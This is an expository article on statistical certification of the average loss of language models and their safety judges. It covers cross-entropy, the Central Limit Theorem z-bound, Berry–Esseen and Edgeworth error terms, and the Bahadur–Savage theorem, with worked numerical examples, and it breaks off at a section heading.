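# Certifying unbounded losses such as cross-entropy with the Central Limit Theorem

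## What certifying an average loss means

A safety certificate for a machine-learning model is a claim about the model's average loss on future inputs. Loss measures how badly the model did on one input, and is zero for a perfect result. The certifier measures the loss on a finite set of test cases and concludes from these losses that the average over all future inputs is below some limit. Researchers now certify language models and the filters that monitor them. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify "judges", models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certify that a model will still meet its limit after further training.

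Standard inequalities turn a test sample into a sound certificate when the loss has a maximum possible value, but cross-entropy, the loss used to train most language models, has no maximum.

### Cross-entropy loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Its cross-entropy loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) give the same definition for a single next word. The loss is 0 if the model gave the correct answer probability 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, and 9.21 nats for a probability of 0.0001. Dividing the probability by ten adds 2.30 nats, so the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

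Lamb and colleagues train their judges on this loss but certify two others, neither of which can exceed 1. One counts wrong verdicts. The other is the Brier loss, which for a yes-or-no verdict is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct verdict. The two columns of losses below differ most on confident mistakes, which are the errors that would worry a safety engineer.

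| Probability of the correct answer | Cross-entropy loss (nats) | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9998 |
| 0.00000001 | 18.42 | 1.0000 |

The loss of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the token losses. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give an answer with probability 0.68 and a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.38 nats. A single very improbable token gives the whole answer a high loss.

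Cross-entropy has no ceiling unless someone imposes one. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) mixes a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose clipping, which replaces every loss above a ceiling U with U. Either way, the certificate applies to an altered loss. Without such a step, a second difficulty is that the loss has no well-understood tail behaviour, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out, so nobody can say beforehand how quickly large losses become rare.

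### Expected loss and sample mean

The expected loss is the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A certificate is about this number, which nobody observes. The sample mean is the average loss over the N test cases that the certifier scored. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. In those terms, the expected loss is the super-population's average loss, which the sample mean estimates. Much of the literature, including Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, calls these two quantities "risk" and "empirical risk".

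The estimate is reliable only if the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every test case comes from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. "Independent" means that knowing one test case gives no information about the others.

Both conditions fail easily. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues require that the monitored model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and mix of user prompts all stay the same between certification and deployment. A change that alters the distribution requires a new certificate. The certificate can cover hostile prompts if the certification sample comes from a distribution that includes them. Independence fails when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting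 for the grouping made the error estimate about three times as large. Picking test cases by a clever rule also breaks independence, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues exclude such rules.

The more individual losses vary, the further the sample mean may fall from the expected loss. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures this variation. Its true value is unknown, like the expected loss, so the certifier estimates it from the sample by dividing the sum of squared distances by N − 1 and taking the square root. The sample mean varies much less than individual losses do because high and low draws partly cancel. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is approximately the sample standard deviation divided by √N, so halving it takes four times as many test cases.

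### What a certificate asserts

The threshold, δ, is the expected loss that the model must not exceed. The certifier uses the sample to compute an upper bound, a number meant to lie above the expected loss, and passes the model if the bound is at most δ. The sample may by chance contain too many easy questions, which can make the bound too low, so the certifier also chooses a failure probability, β, the allowed chance that the bound is too low. Lamb and colleagues set β = 0.05, while Bates and colleagues suggest 0.10 as a representative value.

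This chance concerns the draw of the sample. The expected loss of a given model is a fixed number, and once the sample is drawn, the upper bound either lies above it or does not. If many testers each drew their own sample from the same distribution and computed an upper bound for the same model, coverage would be the long-run proportion of testers whose bound lies above the expected loss. With β = 0.05, it should be at least 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain the 95% of an ordinary confidence interval in the same way and warn that people commonly misread it as the probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have.

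A model whose expected loss exceeds δ can pass only if the upper bound falls below that expected loss, which happens in at most 5% of samples if the method is sound. So if 100 unsafe models are tested, at most five will pass on average. This does not mean that a certified model is safe with probability 95%. If those 100 were the only models tested, every certified model would be unsafe. The share of unsafe models among the certified ones depends on which models are tested, and β does not control that.

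Safety work needs an upper bound because the two possible errors have different consequences. If the bound is needlessly high, a good model fails and its developer pays for more test data or training. If it is too low, an unsafe model passes and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying the text that a language model generates, gives an upper bound on the risk that holds with probability at least 1 − β. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute lower bounds on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. These can prove a model unfit if they are high, but they can't show that it is safe.

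### Strict and asymptotic guarantees

A strict guarantee means that coverage is at least 1 − β at the actual sample size, for every distribution the assumptions allow. An asymptotic guarantee means that coverage approaches 1 − β for each fixed distribution as the sample grows, but it doesn't bound coverage at any given sample size. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, define both formally, calling a strict method "non-asymptotically valid" and an asymptotic one "asymptotically exact pointwise", where "pointwise" means one distribution at a time.

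For example, a tester scores each output 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, so the expected loss is the harm rate. If none of 100 sampled outputs is harmful, the sample mean and sample standard deviation are both 0. The usual asymptotic upper bound adds a multiple of the standard error to the sample mean, so it is also exactly 0, and the tester certifies that the model never produces harmful output. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmark scores when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

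A strict bound is available in this case. If the harm rate is p, the probability that all N outputs are harmless is (1 − p)^N. The largest p for which this probability is at least β is 1 − β^(1/N), which is 0.030 for N = 100 and β = 0.05. The smallest upper bound the tester can certify on the harm rate is therefore about 3%.

Now suppose the true harm rate is one in 1,000. About 90% of samples of 100 outputs contain no harmful output, so the asymptotic bound is 0, and therefore wrong, at least 90% of the time instead of the permitted 5%. With 10,000 outputs, coverage for this model rises to about 93%. But if a model's harm rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 again contains no harmful output about 90% of the time. The approximation eventually works for any fixed harm rate as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all harm rates. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026),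 an econometrics paper, gives the general form of this warning, which is that a test may be valid in the limit for each distribution and still exceed its permitted error rate in large samples.

Strict methods also have a drawback. They usually cover more often than required, so their bounds are higher than necessary and some good models fail. For scores of 0 and 1, Derumigny and colleagues prove that no strict method has coverage that converges to exactly 1 − β uniformly over all rates, so the excess coverage cannot vanish everywhere.

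### A model that passes

Suppose the developer of a language model scores it on N = 1,000 held-out answers, which are correct answers to questions not used in training. For each question, the developer reads off the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer and sums the token losses, so each answer contributes one loss. N counts answers rather than the far more numerous tokens because tokens within an answer depend on one another, and only the answers can be treated as independent draws. Reading off probabilities also removes a source of noise, as Miller notes, since no sampled output enters the score. The only remaining randomness is in which questions the developer drew.

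The sample mean is 0.20 nats, the loss on an answer with probability 0.82. The sample standard deviation is 0.60. The developer set the threshold at δ = 0.25 and the failure probability at β = 0.05.

For an unbounded loss with unknown variance (the square of the standard deviation), Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that "strict certification becomes challenging", and they turn to the Central Limit Theorem. By this theorem, the mean of many independent losses with finite variance approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The resulting upper bound, the z-bound, is

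z-bound = sample mean + z(1 − β) × sample standard deviation / √N

Here z(1 − β) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability 1 − β. For β = 0.05 it is 1.645. The more familiar 1.96 is for two-sided intervals, which split the 5% between both ends. Bates and colleagues give the same formula for settings where no strict bound is available. Like Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, they present it as asymptotic.

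In the example, the standard error is 0.60/√1,000 = 0.0190, and 1.645 times that is 0.031. Adding this to the mean gives a z-bound of 0.231 nats, which is below 0.25, so the model passes. With the same mean and standard deviation on 100 answers, the bound would be 0.299 and the model would fail. It would need at least 390 answers to pass.

The losses behind these figures must be lopsided, because they cannot fall below zero and their standard deviation is three times their mean. Skewness, written γ, measures this. It is the third central moment (the average cubed difference from the mean) divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is large and positive when a few losses are very large. For non-negative losses with this mean and standard deviation, skewness is at least 2.67, which occurs when nine answers in ten have zero loss and the tenth has a loss of 2 nats, but it can be far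 higher. The gap between the sample mean and the threshold is 0.05 nats per answer, or 50 nats over the whole sample. Replacing six zero-loss answers with six that have probability 0.0001 would add about 55 nats, which is enough to close the gap.

The difficulty is that the sample may not contain such answers in their true proportion. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) describes distributions whose typical samples look almost normal, with a small variance, while a few rare but legitimate observations determine where the mean lies. A 1956 theorem rules out a useful strict bound for unbounded losses in general, so the developer cannot replace the z-bound with a safer formula without making a further assumption. The z-bound's coverage error approaches 5% as N goes to infinity, but the developer has 1,000 answers and needs to know how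 often a model with an expected loss above 0.25 would pass on a sample of that size.

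## The normal approximation and its error, from 1908 on

The z-bound is the one-sided form of the standard two-sided interval, which DiCiccio and Efron call "by far the favorite approximation" for confidence intervals. It rests on a limit theorem, which does not determine how often the bound fails at a finite sample size. Statisticians have studied that failure rate since 1908.

### From the Central Limit Theorem to the z-bound

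Write μ for the expected loss, σ for the true standard deviation of a single loss and S for the sample standard deviation. Suppose for a moment that the certifier knows σ. The Central Limit Theorem concerns the standardized mean,

Z = √N × (sample mean − μ) / σ

If the losses are i.i.d. and their variance is finite and nonzero, then as N grows, the probability that Z is at most x approaches Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The individual losses need not be normal.

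In practice the certifier has only S, and so works with the studentized mean,

T = √N × (sample mean − μ) / S

T equals Z multiplied by σ/S. By the law of large numbers, S approaches σ as the sample grows, so σ/S approaches 1. Slutsky's theorem says that multiplying by a quantity that approaches 1 leaves a limiting distribution unchanged, so T has the same normal limit as Z. Bowyer and colleagues derive the usual error bars for language-model evaluations in the same way. A slightly weaker condition than finite variance is enough. Giné, Götze and Mason (1997), in *When is the Student t-statistic asymptotically standard normal?*, proved that T has a standard normal limit exactly when the losses are "in the domain of attraction of the normal law", which means that their sums, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution. This class contains every distribution with finite variance and a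 few whose tails are just heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

The rest is algebra. For large N, T falls below −z(1 − β) with probability of about β. Whenever it does not, multiplying both sides by S/√N and rearranging gives

μ ≤ sample mean + z(1 − β) × S/√N

The right-hand side is the z-bound. The rearrangement is exact, so the z-bound fails precisely when T is below −z(1 − β), meaning that the sample mean is below the true mean by more than z(1 − β) estimated standard errors. The failure rate therefore depends only on the lower tail of T.

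### Student's t

W. S. Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out the distribution of T for normal data in 1908. If the losses are normal, the sample mean and S are independent, and μ and σ cancel out of T, so its distribution depends only on N. T then follows Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because S is sometimes too small by chance. Replacing the normal percentile with the corresponding percentile of Student's distribution gives the t-bound. For normal losses, this bound is strict, with coverage of exactly 1 − β at every sample size of two or more.

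At β = 0.05, the Student's t multiplier is 1.833 for N = 10, 1.660 for N = 100 and 1.646 for N = 1,000, compared with 1.645 for the z-bound. If the losses are normally distributed, the z-bound fails about 6.7% of the time with N = 10 and 5.02% with N = 1,000, instead of 5%. *On the Berry–Esseen bound for the Student statistic* (Pinelis, 2011) quotes a result that the Student's t and normal distribution functions differ by less than 0.158/(N − 1) when N is at least 5. Switching to Student's t raises the developer's upper bound of 0.231 nats by 0.00003 nats.

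Cross-entropy losses are skewed, and Student's multiplier does not correct for this. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, compared the leading error terms of two-sided 95% intervals. With normal percentiles (and N instead of N − 1 in the variance estimate), the coverage error is proportional to 0.14κ − 2.12γ² − 3.35, where γ is the skewness and κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. With Student's percentiles, the constant −3.35 disappears and the other terms are unchanged. Pinelis doubts that Student's statistic is suitable at all when the data are strongly skewed.

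### The Berry–Esseen theorem

Andrew Berry in 1941 and Carl-Gustav Esseen in 1942 independently proved how fast the Central Limit Theorem takes effect. For every sample size N and every x,

|P(Z ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × ρ / √N

Here ρ, which is at least 1, is the average of |loss − μ|³ divided by σ³. Unlike skewness, it uses absolute distances, so deviations above and below the mean add up instead of cancelling. The constant C is the same for all distributions.

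Esseen's original value for C was 7.59. By 2011 it was down to 0.4748, which Shevtsova (2011) proved in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*. The current value is 0.4690, according to He and Cheng (2026) in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*. Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be lower than 0.4097, and whether 0.4097 works for every N is still open. He and Cheng proved that it works for all sufficiently large N, but their proof applies only from N = 2exp(10¹⁷), a number with about 43 quadrillion digits. They suppose that counterexamples exist at arbitrarily large sample sizes, take the worst distribution at each size, and show that these distributions converge to a particular two-valued distribution, for which an earlier theorem rules out a violation.

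The guarantee is strict, but weak at realistic sample sizes. Exponentially distributed losses, a standard example of right skew, have ρ = 2.41 and γ = 2. With N = 10,000, their guaranteed error is 0.4690 × 2.41/100, or about 0.011, so an upper bound that used the true σ and aimed at a 5% failure rate would fail at most 6.1% of the time. A refined inequality by Shevtsova, which replaces Cρ with 0.3328(ρ + 0.429), lowers the error to 0.0095. With the constant 0.4690, these losses need about 1.3 million test cases to bring the guaranteed error below 0.001. Even the most favourable case, ρ = 1, which arises only when the loss has two equally likely values, needs about 220,000. The conjectured constant would only reduce that to 168,000.

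The bound is this loose largely because it must also hold for distributions with only a few possible values. For these, the cumulative distribution of the sample mean rises in jumps, which a smooth normal curve cannot match. The distribution that forces C to be at least 0.4097 takes two values, with probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.58, and is barely skewed. For exponential losses, which vary continuously, the largest actual gap at N = 10,000 is about 0.0013.

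If the certifier knew σ and ρ, the theorem would yield a strict certificate. Suppose the developer's sample mean of 0.20 nats and sample standard deviation of 0.60 are also the true values, and the losses have the least skewed distribution these values allow, with one answer in ten at 2 nats and the rest at zero. Then ρ is 2.73, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.041 at N = 1,000. The certifier can allow for this error by aiming for a failure rate of 0.0095 instead of 0.05. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.35 and the upper bound from 0.231 to 0.245 nats, still below the threshold of 0.25.

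But the certifier knows neither number. Estimating ρ from the sample does not help, because if the sample happens to lack the largest losses, the estimates of both ρ and μ will be too low. The certifier can assume an upper limit on ρ, but cannot confirm it from the test cases.

Estimating σ makes the guarantee far worse. Pinelis proved explicit bounds of the same type for a statistic closely related to T, and they apply to T after a small adjustment to the normal curve. They involve moments up to the sixth, so they require knowing even more about the largest losses. For exponential losses and N = 10,000, his best set of constants bounds the error by about 0.53, compared with 0.011 when σ is known. A certifier aiming for a 5% failure rate could then guarantee only that the rate is at most about 58%, which is useless. For a symmetric distribution with light tails, Pinelis obtained 0.068 at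 the same sample size, which is still larger than the 5% target.

### Why right skew makes upper bounds fail

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error in the worst case. An Edgeworth expansion instead estimates the actual error, including its sign, by adding correction terms in powers of 1/√N to the normal curve. For known σ, its first correction is

P(Z ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) − γ(x² − 1)φ(x) / (6√N)

where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. At x = −1.645 the correction is negative if γ is positive. So with known σ, right skew makes an upper bound fail slightly *less* often than intended, because the mean of right-skewed losses has a short lower tail. Basu, in *Conservatism of the z confidence interval*, reports a related result for two-sided intervals with known σ: over all distributions with a single peak, the minimum coverage is very close to the nominal level.

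Estimating σ reverses the sign of the error. In a right-skewed sample, the same few large losses raise both the sample mean and S. If the sample contains too few of them, both are too low, so the z-bound adds a small margin when it should add a large one.

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. The covariance of the sample mean and the sample variance is the third central moment divided by N. It follows that, for a given value of Z, the ratio S/σ is on average about 1 + γZ/(2√N). Dividing Z by this ratio gives

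T ≈ Z − γZ²/(2√N)

Near Z = −z, T is therefore lower than Z by about γz²/(2√N). This shift adds γz²φ(z)/(2√N) to the probability that T falls below −z. Combining it with the correction for known σ gives the failure rate of the z-bound:

failure rate ≈ β − γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6√N) + γz²φ(z)/(2√N) = β + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√N)

For β = 0.05, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so the failure rate is about 0.05 + 0.110γ/√N.

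In the two-valued example above, a sample of 1,000 answers should contain about 100 losses of 2 nats. Suppose it contains only 85. The sample mean is then 0.170 instead of 0.200, and S is also low, at 0.558 instead of 0.600. With the true σ, the upper bound would be 0.201, just above the expected loss of 0.200, but the z-bound is 0.199 and fails. The bound with the true σ fails when there are 84 or fewer large losses, which has a probability of 4.9%. The z-bound fails at 85 or fewer, with a probability of 6.1%. The formula, with γ = 2.67, predicts 5.9% for the z-bound. Using Student's t instead would lower the failure probability by less than 0.02 percentage points.

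Gerlovina and Hubbard (2021) trace the history of the expansion in *General order adjusted Edgeworth expansions for generalized t-tests*. Kai Lai Chung derived the first version for a studentized mean. Bhattacharya and Ghosh later generalized such expansions, but required six finite moments for a single correction term. Hall (1987), in *Edgeworth Expansion for Student's t Statistic Under Minimal Moment Conditions*, called such requirements "unrealistically stringent" and reduced them to the moments that appear in the expansion itself, three for the first correction. Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, gave the one-sided coverage formula that Owen reproduces. The formula includes this correction and the next one, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

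The expansion also requires the losses to vary smoothly enough. Cross-entropy plausibly meets this condition, but a score of 0 or 1 does not. For such scores, the jumps in the sample mean cause errors as large as those from skewness.

Requiring three finite moments still assumes something about losses nobody has seen. Hall and Wang, in *Exact convergence rate and leading term in central limit theorem*, found the leading error of T without this assumption. They show that the part of this error due to extreme data comes mainly from the largest observation in the sample. If the third moment is finite, their leading term becomes the correction γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/(6√N) given above.

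### How many test cases the correction calls for

To keep the failure rate below 6% when the target is 5%, the excess 0.110γ/√N must be at most 0.01, so N must be at least about 121γ². This is about 490 for exponential losses and 12,100 for losses with a skewness of 10. The textbook advice that 30 observations are enough meets this standard only if γ is at most 0.5.

If the true mean and standard deviation of the developer's losses match the sample, their skewness is at least 2.67, and the rule requires at least 860 answers. With the 1,000 answers available, the certificate meets the rule only if the skewness is at most 2.87, which is close to that minimum. At a skewness of 10, the formula gives a failure rate of 8.5% for 1,000 answers, and the term in 1/N raises it to about 9.5%.

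Hoglund (1991) derived the same rule in *Bounds for the sample size to justify normal approximation*, using the Edgeworth expansion for an error of one percentage point in each 5% tail. He also shows that the rule is unchanged when Student's percentiles replace the normal ones. He starts from an older and much more lenient rule in William Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling, that N should exceed 25 times the squared skewness.

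Cochran's rule is for two-sided 95% intervals, which explains the difference. Right skew makes the upper end of an interval fail too often and the lower end too rarely. To leading order these two errors cancel in the total coverage, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. For a total error of one point in a 95% interval, Hoglund requires 28 + 25γ² − 1.6κ observations, a formula that includes Cochran's 25γ². For exponential losses and a 90% interval, he finds that 55 observations keep the total error to two points, but keeping each tail within one point takes 486.

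A safety certificate uses only the upper end of the interval, so errors at the two ends cannot offset each other. A certifier who applied Cochran's rule to the z-bound with β = 0.05 would accept a failure rate of about 7.2%. Reports that ordinary intervals do well on skewed data need the same caution. For example, Owen returned to Hall's formulas because Student's intervals had proved surprisingly robust in a type of numerical integration, but those intervals were two-sided.

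Hoglund also describes a corrected interval that earlier authors had proposed. For an upper bound, the correction replaces the multiplier z with z + γ(2z² + 1)/(6√N), where γ is the skewness, estimated from the sample. This removes the leading error and leaves one of order 1/N, but the guarantee is still asymptotic. With a skewness of 2.67 and 1,000 answers, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.735 and the developer's bound from 0.231 to 0.233 nats.

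### Smaller failure probabilities

Safety work often requires a failure probability β well below 5%. As β decreases, the failure rate exceeds it by less in absolute terms but by more relative to β. The table uses the leading correction, and its last column gives the sample size at which the failure rate is a fifth above β, as when it is 6% instead of 5%.

| β | Multiplier z | Failure rate for γ = 2, N = 1,000 | Excess relative to β | N for an excess of one fifth |
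|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 0.057 | 14% | 121γ² |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 0.0133 | 33% | 690γ² |
| 0.001 | 3.090 | 0.0017 | 71% | 3,180γ² |

For small β, φ(z)/β is close to z, so the relative excess is roughly γz³/(3√N), which grows with the cube of the multiplier z. For exponential losses at β = 0.001, the term in 1/N raises the failure rate further, from 0.0017 to about 0.0020, twice the permitted rate. A sample large enough for a 5% certificate can therefore be far too small for a 0.1% certificate on the same model.

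### The skewness is unknown too

These sample sizes all depend on the true γ. Hoglund suggests estimating γ from a first sample and enlarging the sample until it satisfies the rule. He adds that his rule is meant to give the right sample size, not a conservative one.

The estimate is least reliable when the skewness is greatest. Suppose a large loss occurs with a small probability p and all other losses are close to zero. The skewness is then about 1/√p, so 121γ² is about 121/p, and the rule requires a sample large enough to contain roughly 121 large losses. A certifier whose sample contains none may not suspect that they exist.

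For example, suppose that one answer in 10,000 has a loss of 50 nats, as happens when five of its tokens each have a probability of about one in 22,000, and that the remaining answers follow the two-valued distribution above. These rare answers raise the expected loss only from 0.200 to 0.205 nats, but they raise the skewness from 2.67 to about 27 and the required sample from 860 to about 90,000. About 90% of samples of 1,000 answers contain none of them. Such a sample typically has a skewness near 2.67 and appears to satisfy the rule, with a predicted failure rate of 5.9%, but the z-bound's actual failure rate is about 8%. Rarer and larger losses would be even harder to detect, and the 1956 theorem relies on the fact that no finite sample can exclude them.

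## The 1956 proof that unrestricted losses cannot be certified

Rare, high-loss answers make the z-bound fail, and neither Student's multiplier nor a correction for skewness fully fixes it. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no upper bound computed from a finite sample is both strict and useful unless the certifier restricts the possible losses beforehand.

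### The theorem and its three conditions

The theorem is about a class of distributions, meaning all those that the certifier has not ruled out before sampling. A set of lecture notes, *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, gives its three conditions:

- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- The class is convex, which means that any mixture of two of its members is also a member. (To draw from a mixture, toss a biased coin and draw from one distribution or the other, depending on the result.)

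If a test of the hypothesis that the mean equals a given number rejects at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the corollary for confidence intervals. If an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − β under every distribution in the class, it also contains every other number with probability at least 1 − β.

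The conditions are easy to meet. The class of all distributions with a finite mean meets them, and so does the much smaller class of distributions with only finitely many possible values. The class of normal distributions does not meet them, because a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal. This is why Student's bound can be strict for normal losses. The theorem also does not apply to losses with a known ceiling, since their mean cannot exceed the ceiling.

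Chen explains that Bahadur and Savage also allowed the certifier to examine the losses one at a time and decide at each step, even at random, whether to draw another. The theorem holds as long as the sampling is certain to stop eventually, so collecting more data whenever the results look odd does not get around it.

Unrestricted losses cannot be certified because a tiny change in a distribution can move its mean by any amount. According to *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016), the 1956 finding was that any distribution with one mean is well approximated by distributions with a different mean. The blog post *You can't estimate the mean* gives an extreme case. If a quantity is always 0 and 0.001% of the probability is moved to 10⁸⁵, the mean becomes 10⁸⁰, but 99% of samples of 1,000 still consist entirely of zeros.

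### The proof for losses that cannot be negative

Bates and colleagues state the important consequence for certificates. If an upper bound is strict for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean, it must be infinite with probability at least 1 − β. They derive this from the three conditions above, but non-negative losses do not satisfy all of them, since no such loss has a mean of −1. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the theorem only for outcomes unbounded in both directions. The result for losses is still correct, because the proof only requires raising the mean. The version below adapts their argument.

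Let the upper bound B be a fixed rule that turns N losses into a number or infinity. Suppose B is strict, meaning that for every distribution, it lies below the expected loss with probability at most β. Let P be any distribution with mean μ, and let m be any number, however large. Write Pr_P for probabilities when the losses come from P.

**A rare, huge loss can raise the mean above m.** Let Q be the mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and gives a loss of L with probability ε. Its mean is (1 − ε)μ + εL, which exceeds m for any fixed ε > 0 if L is large enough.

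**Compare the samples.** With probability (1 − ε)^N, all N draws from Q come from P. In that case the sample has exactly the distribution of a sample from P, and B, which depends only on the sample, behaves exactly as it would under P. Therefore

Pr_Q(B < m) ≥ (1 − ε)^N × Pr_P(B < m)

**Use strictness under Q.** The mean of Q is greater than m, so whenever B is below m, it is also below the expected loss. Strictness allows this with probability at most β, so the left-hand side is at most β. Dividing by (1 − ε)^N gives

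Pr_P(B < m) ≤ β / (1 − ε)^N

**Let L grow, then let ε shrink.** The right-hand side contains neither L nor m. By making L larger, we can make m as large as we like, so the inequality holds for every m. Hence the probability under P that B is finite is also at most β/(1 − ε)^N. Now let ε approach zero. Since N is fixed, (1 − ε)^N approaches 1, which leaves

Pr_P(B is finite) ≤ β

So B is infinite with probability at least 1 − β under every P, which completes the proof.

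P can be the loss distribution of a perfect model, which gives every correct answer probability 1 and so always has zero loss. When β = 0.05, even this model gets a finite upper bound at most 5% of the time, so it passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the threshold. A certifier can reach this limit without looking at any losses, by reporting an upper bound of infinity with probability 95% and zero otherwise. This procedure is strict, and no strict procedure passes good models more often.

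The same proof shows that the z-bound's worst-case coverage is zero. An upper bound with coverage of at least c under every distribution must be infinite with probability at least c, but the z-bound is always finite. So for any coverage above zero, however low, there is a distribution of losses under which the z-bound's coverage is lower. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that this also applies to intervals based on Edgeworth expansions and to the bootstrap, which estimates the error of the mean by drawing new samples from the original one. Bootstrap samples cannot contain a large loss that the original sample lacks.

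The proof does not rule out lower bounds on the expected loss, because mixing in a few zero losses reduces the mean only slightly. By Markov's inequality, the sample mean of non-negative losses exceeds μ/β with probability at most β, where μ is the expected loss. So β times the sample mean is a strict but weak lower bound on μ. For a sample mean of 0.20 nats and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.01 nats. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only that the data are non-negative, even if their variance is infinite. By the proof above, such tests can give evidence that an expected loss is too high, but never that it is low enough.

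### Why finite variance does not help

The Central Limit Theorem requires a finite variance, and one might think that the proof works only by violating this requirement. It does not. If P has variance σ², the variance of the mixture Q is

(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(L − μ)²

This is finite for every L. The proof uses larger and larger values of L, but none of its distributions has infinite variance. Their higher moments are also finite, and Romano and Wolf note that the impossibility remains even if all moments are finite. If the losses under P have a maximum, the losses under Q do too, so knowing that a maximum exists is not enough.

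The proof no longer works if the certifier knows that the variance is at most v. In that case, L − μ can be at most √(v/(ε(1 − ε))), so the rare loss raises the mean by at most √(vε/(1 − ε)), which shrinks to zero as ε does. Derumigny and colleagues impose conditions on moments for this reason, and the strict bounds published since 1963 all depend on some such restriction.

The certifier cannot obtain the limit from the sample. Chen's notes include a further corollary that no number computed from the data exceeds the true variance with probability bounded away from zero across the whole class. The same is true of the largest possible loss. Adding a rare, huge loss can make both quantities arbitrarily large while leaving most samples unchanged. A procedure that first bounds the variance from the data and then uses that bound to certify the mean therefore fails at the first step.

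### One answer in 2,000

The developer's model passed with a z-bound of 0.231 nats on 1,000 answers. Suppose the sample mean of 0.20 and standard deviation of 0.60 are the true values for the losses on all but one in 2,000 answers, and each remaining answer has a loss of 200 nats. An answer of 20 tokens has this loss if the model gives each token a probability of about one in 22,000. The expected loss is then 0.9995 × 0.20 + 0.0005 × 200, or 0.30 nats, so the model should fail.

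A sample of 1,000 contains no costly answers with probability 0.9995^1,000, or about 0.61. In those samples the z-bound is typically near 0.231 and almost never reaches 0.30. A single costly answer raises the sample mean to about 0.40 and the z-bound to about 0.73. The bound therefore covers the expected loss only when the sample contains a costly answer, so its coverage is about 39% instead of 95%.

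As with milder skew, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation are too low together. When the sample contains no high-loss answers, its mean is 0.20 instead of 0.30, and its standard deviation is 0.60 instead of 4.51. With the true standard deviation, the upper bound would be 0.20 + 1.645 × 4.51/√1,000 = 0.43 nats. This is above the true mean of 0.30, so the bound would hold despite the low sample mean.

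Some samples without a very large loss still fail, because ordinary variation lifts the z-bound above 0.25. If the other losses follow the two-valued distribution used earlier (one answer in ten at 2 nats and the rest at zero), about 82% of these samples pass. Overall, the unsafe model passes about 49% of the time, almost ten times the permitted rate.

No other method could tell the two models apart from such a sample. A safe model without the high-loss answers would have an expected loss of 0.20. With probability 0.61, a sample from the unsafe model contains no high-loss answers, and it then has the same distribution as a sample from the safe model. Any rule therefore passes the unsafe model at least 0.61 times as often as the safe one, so a rule that passes the unsafe model at most 5% of the time can pass the safe model at most 8.2% of the time. If the high-loss answers are instead one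 in 100,000, with a loss of 10,000 nats each, the unsafe model's expected loss is still 0.30, but the limit for the safe model falls to 5.05%. Making these answers still rarer and their losses larger, with the expected loss held at 0.30, brings the limit down toward the theorem's 5%.

### Pointwise and uniform convergence

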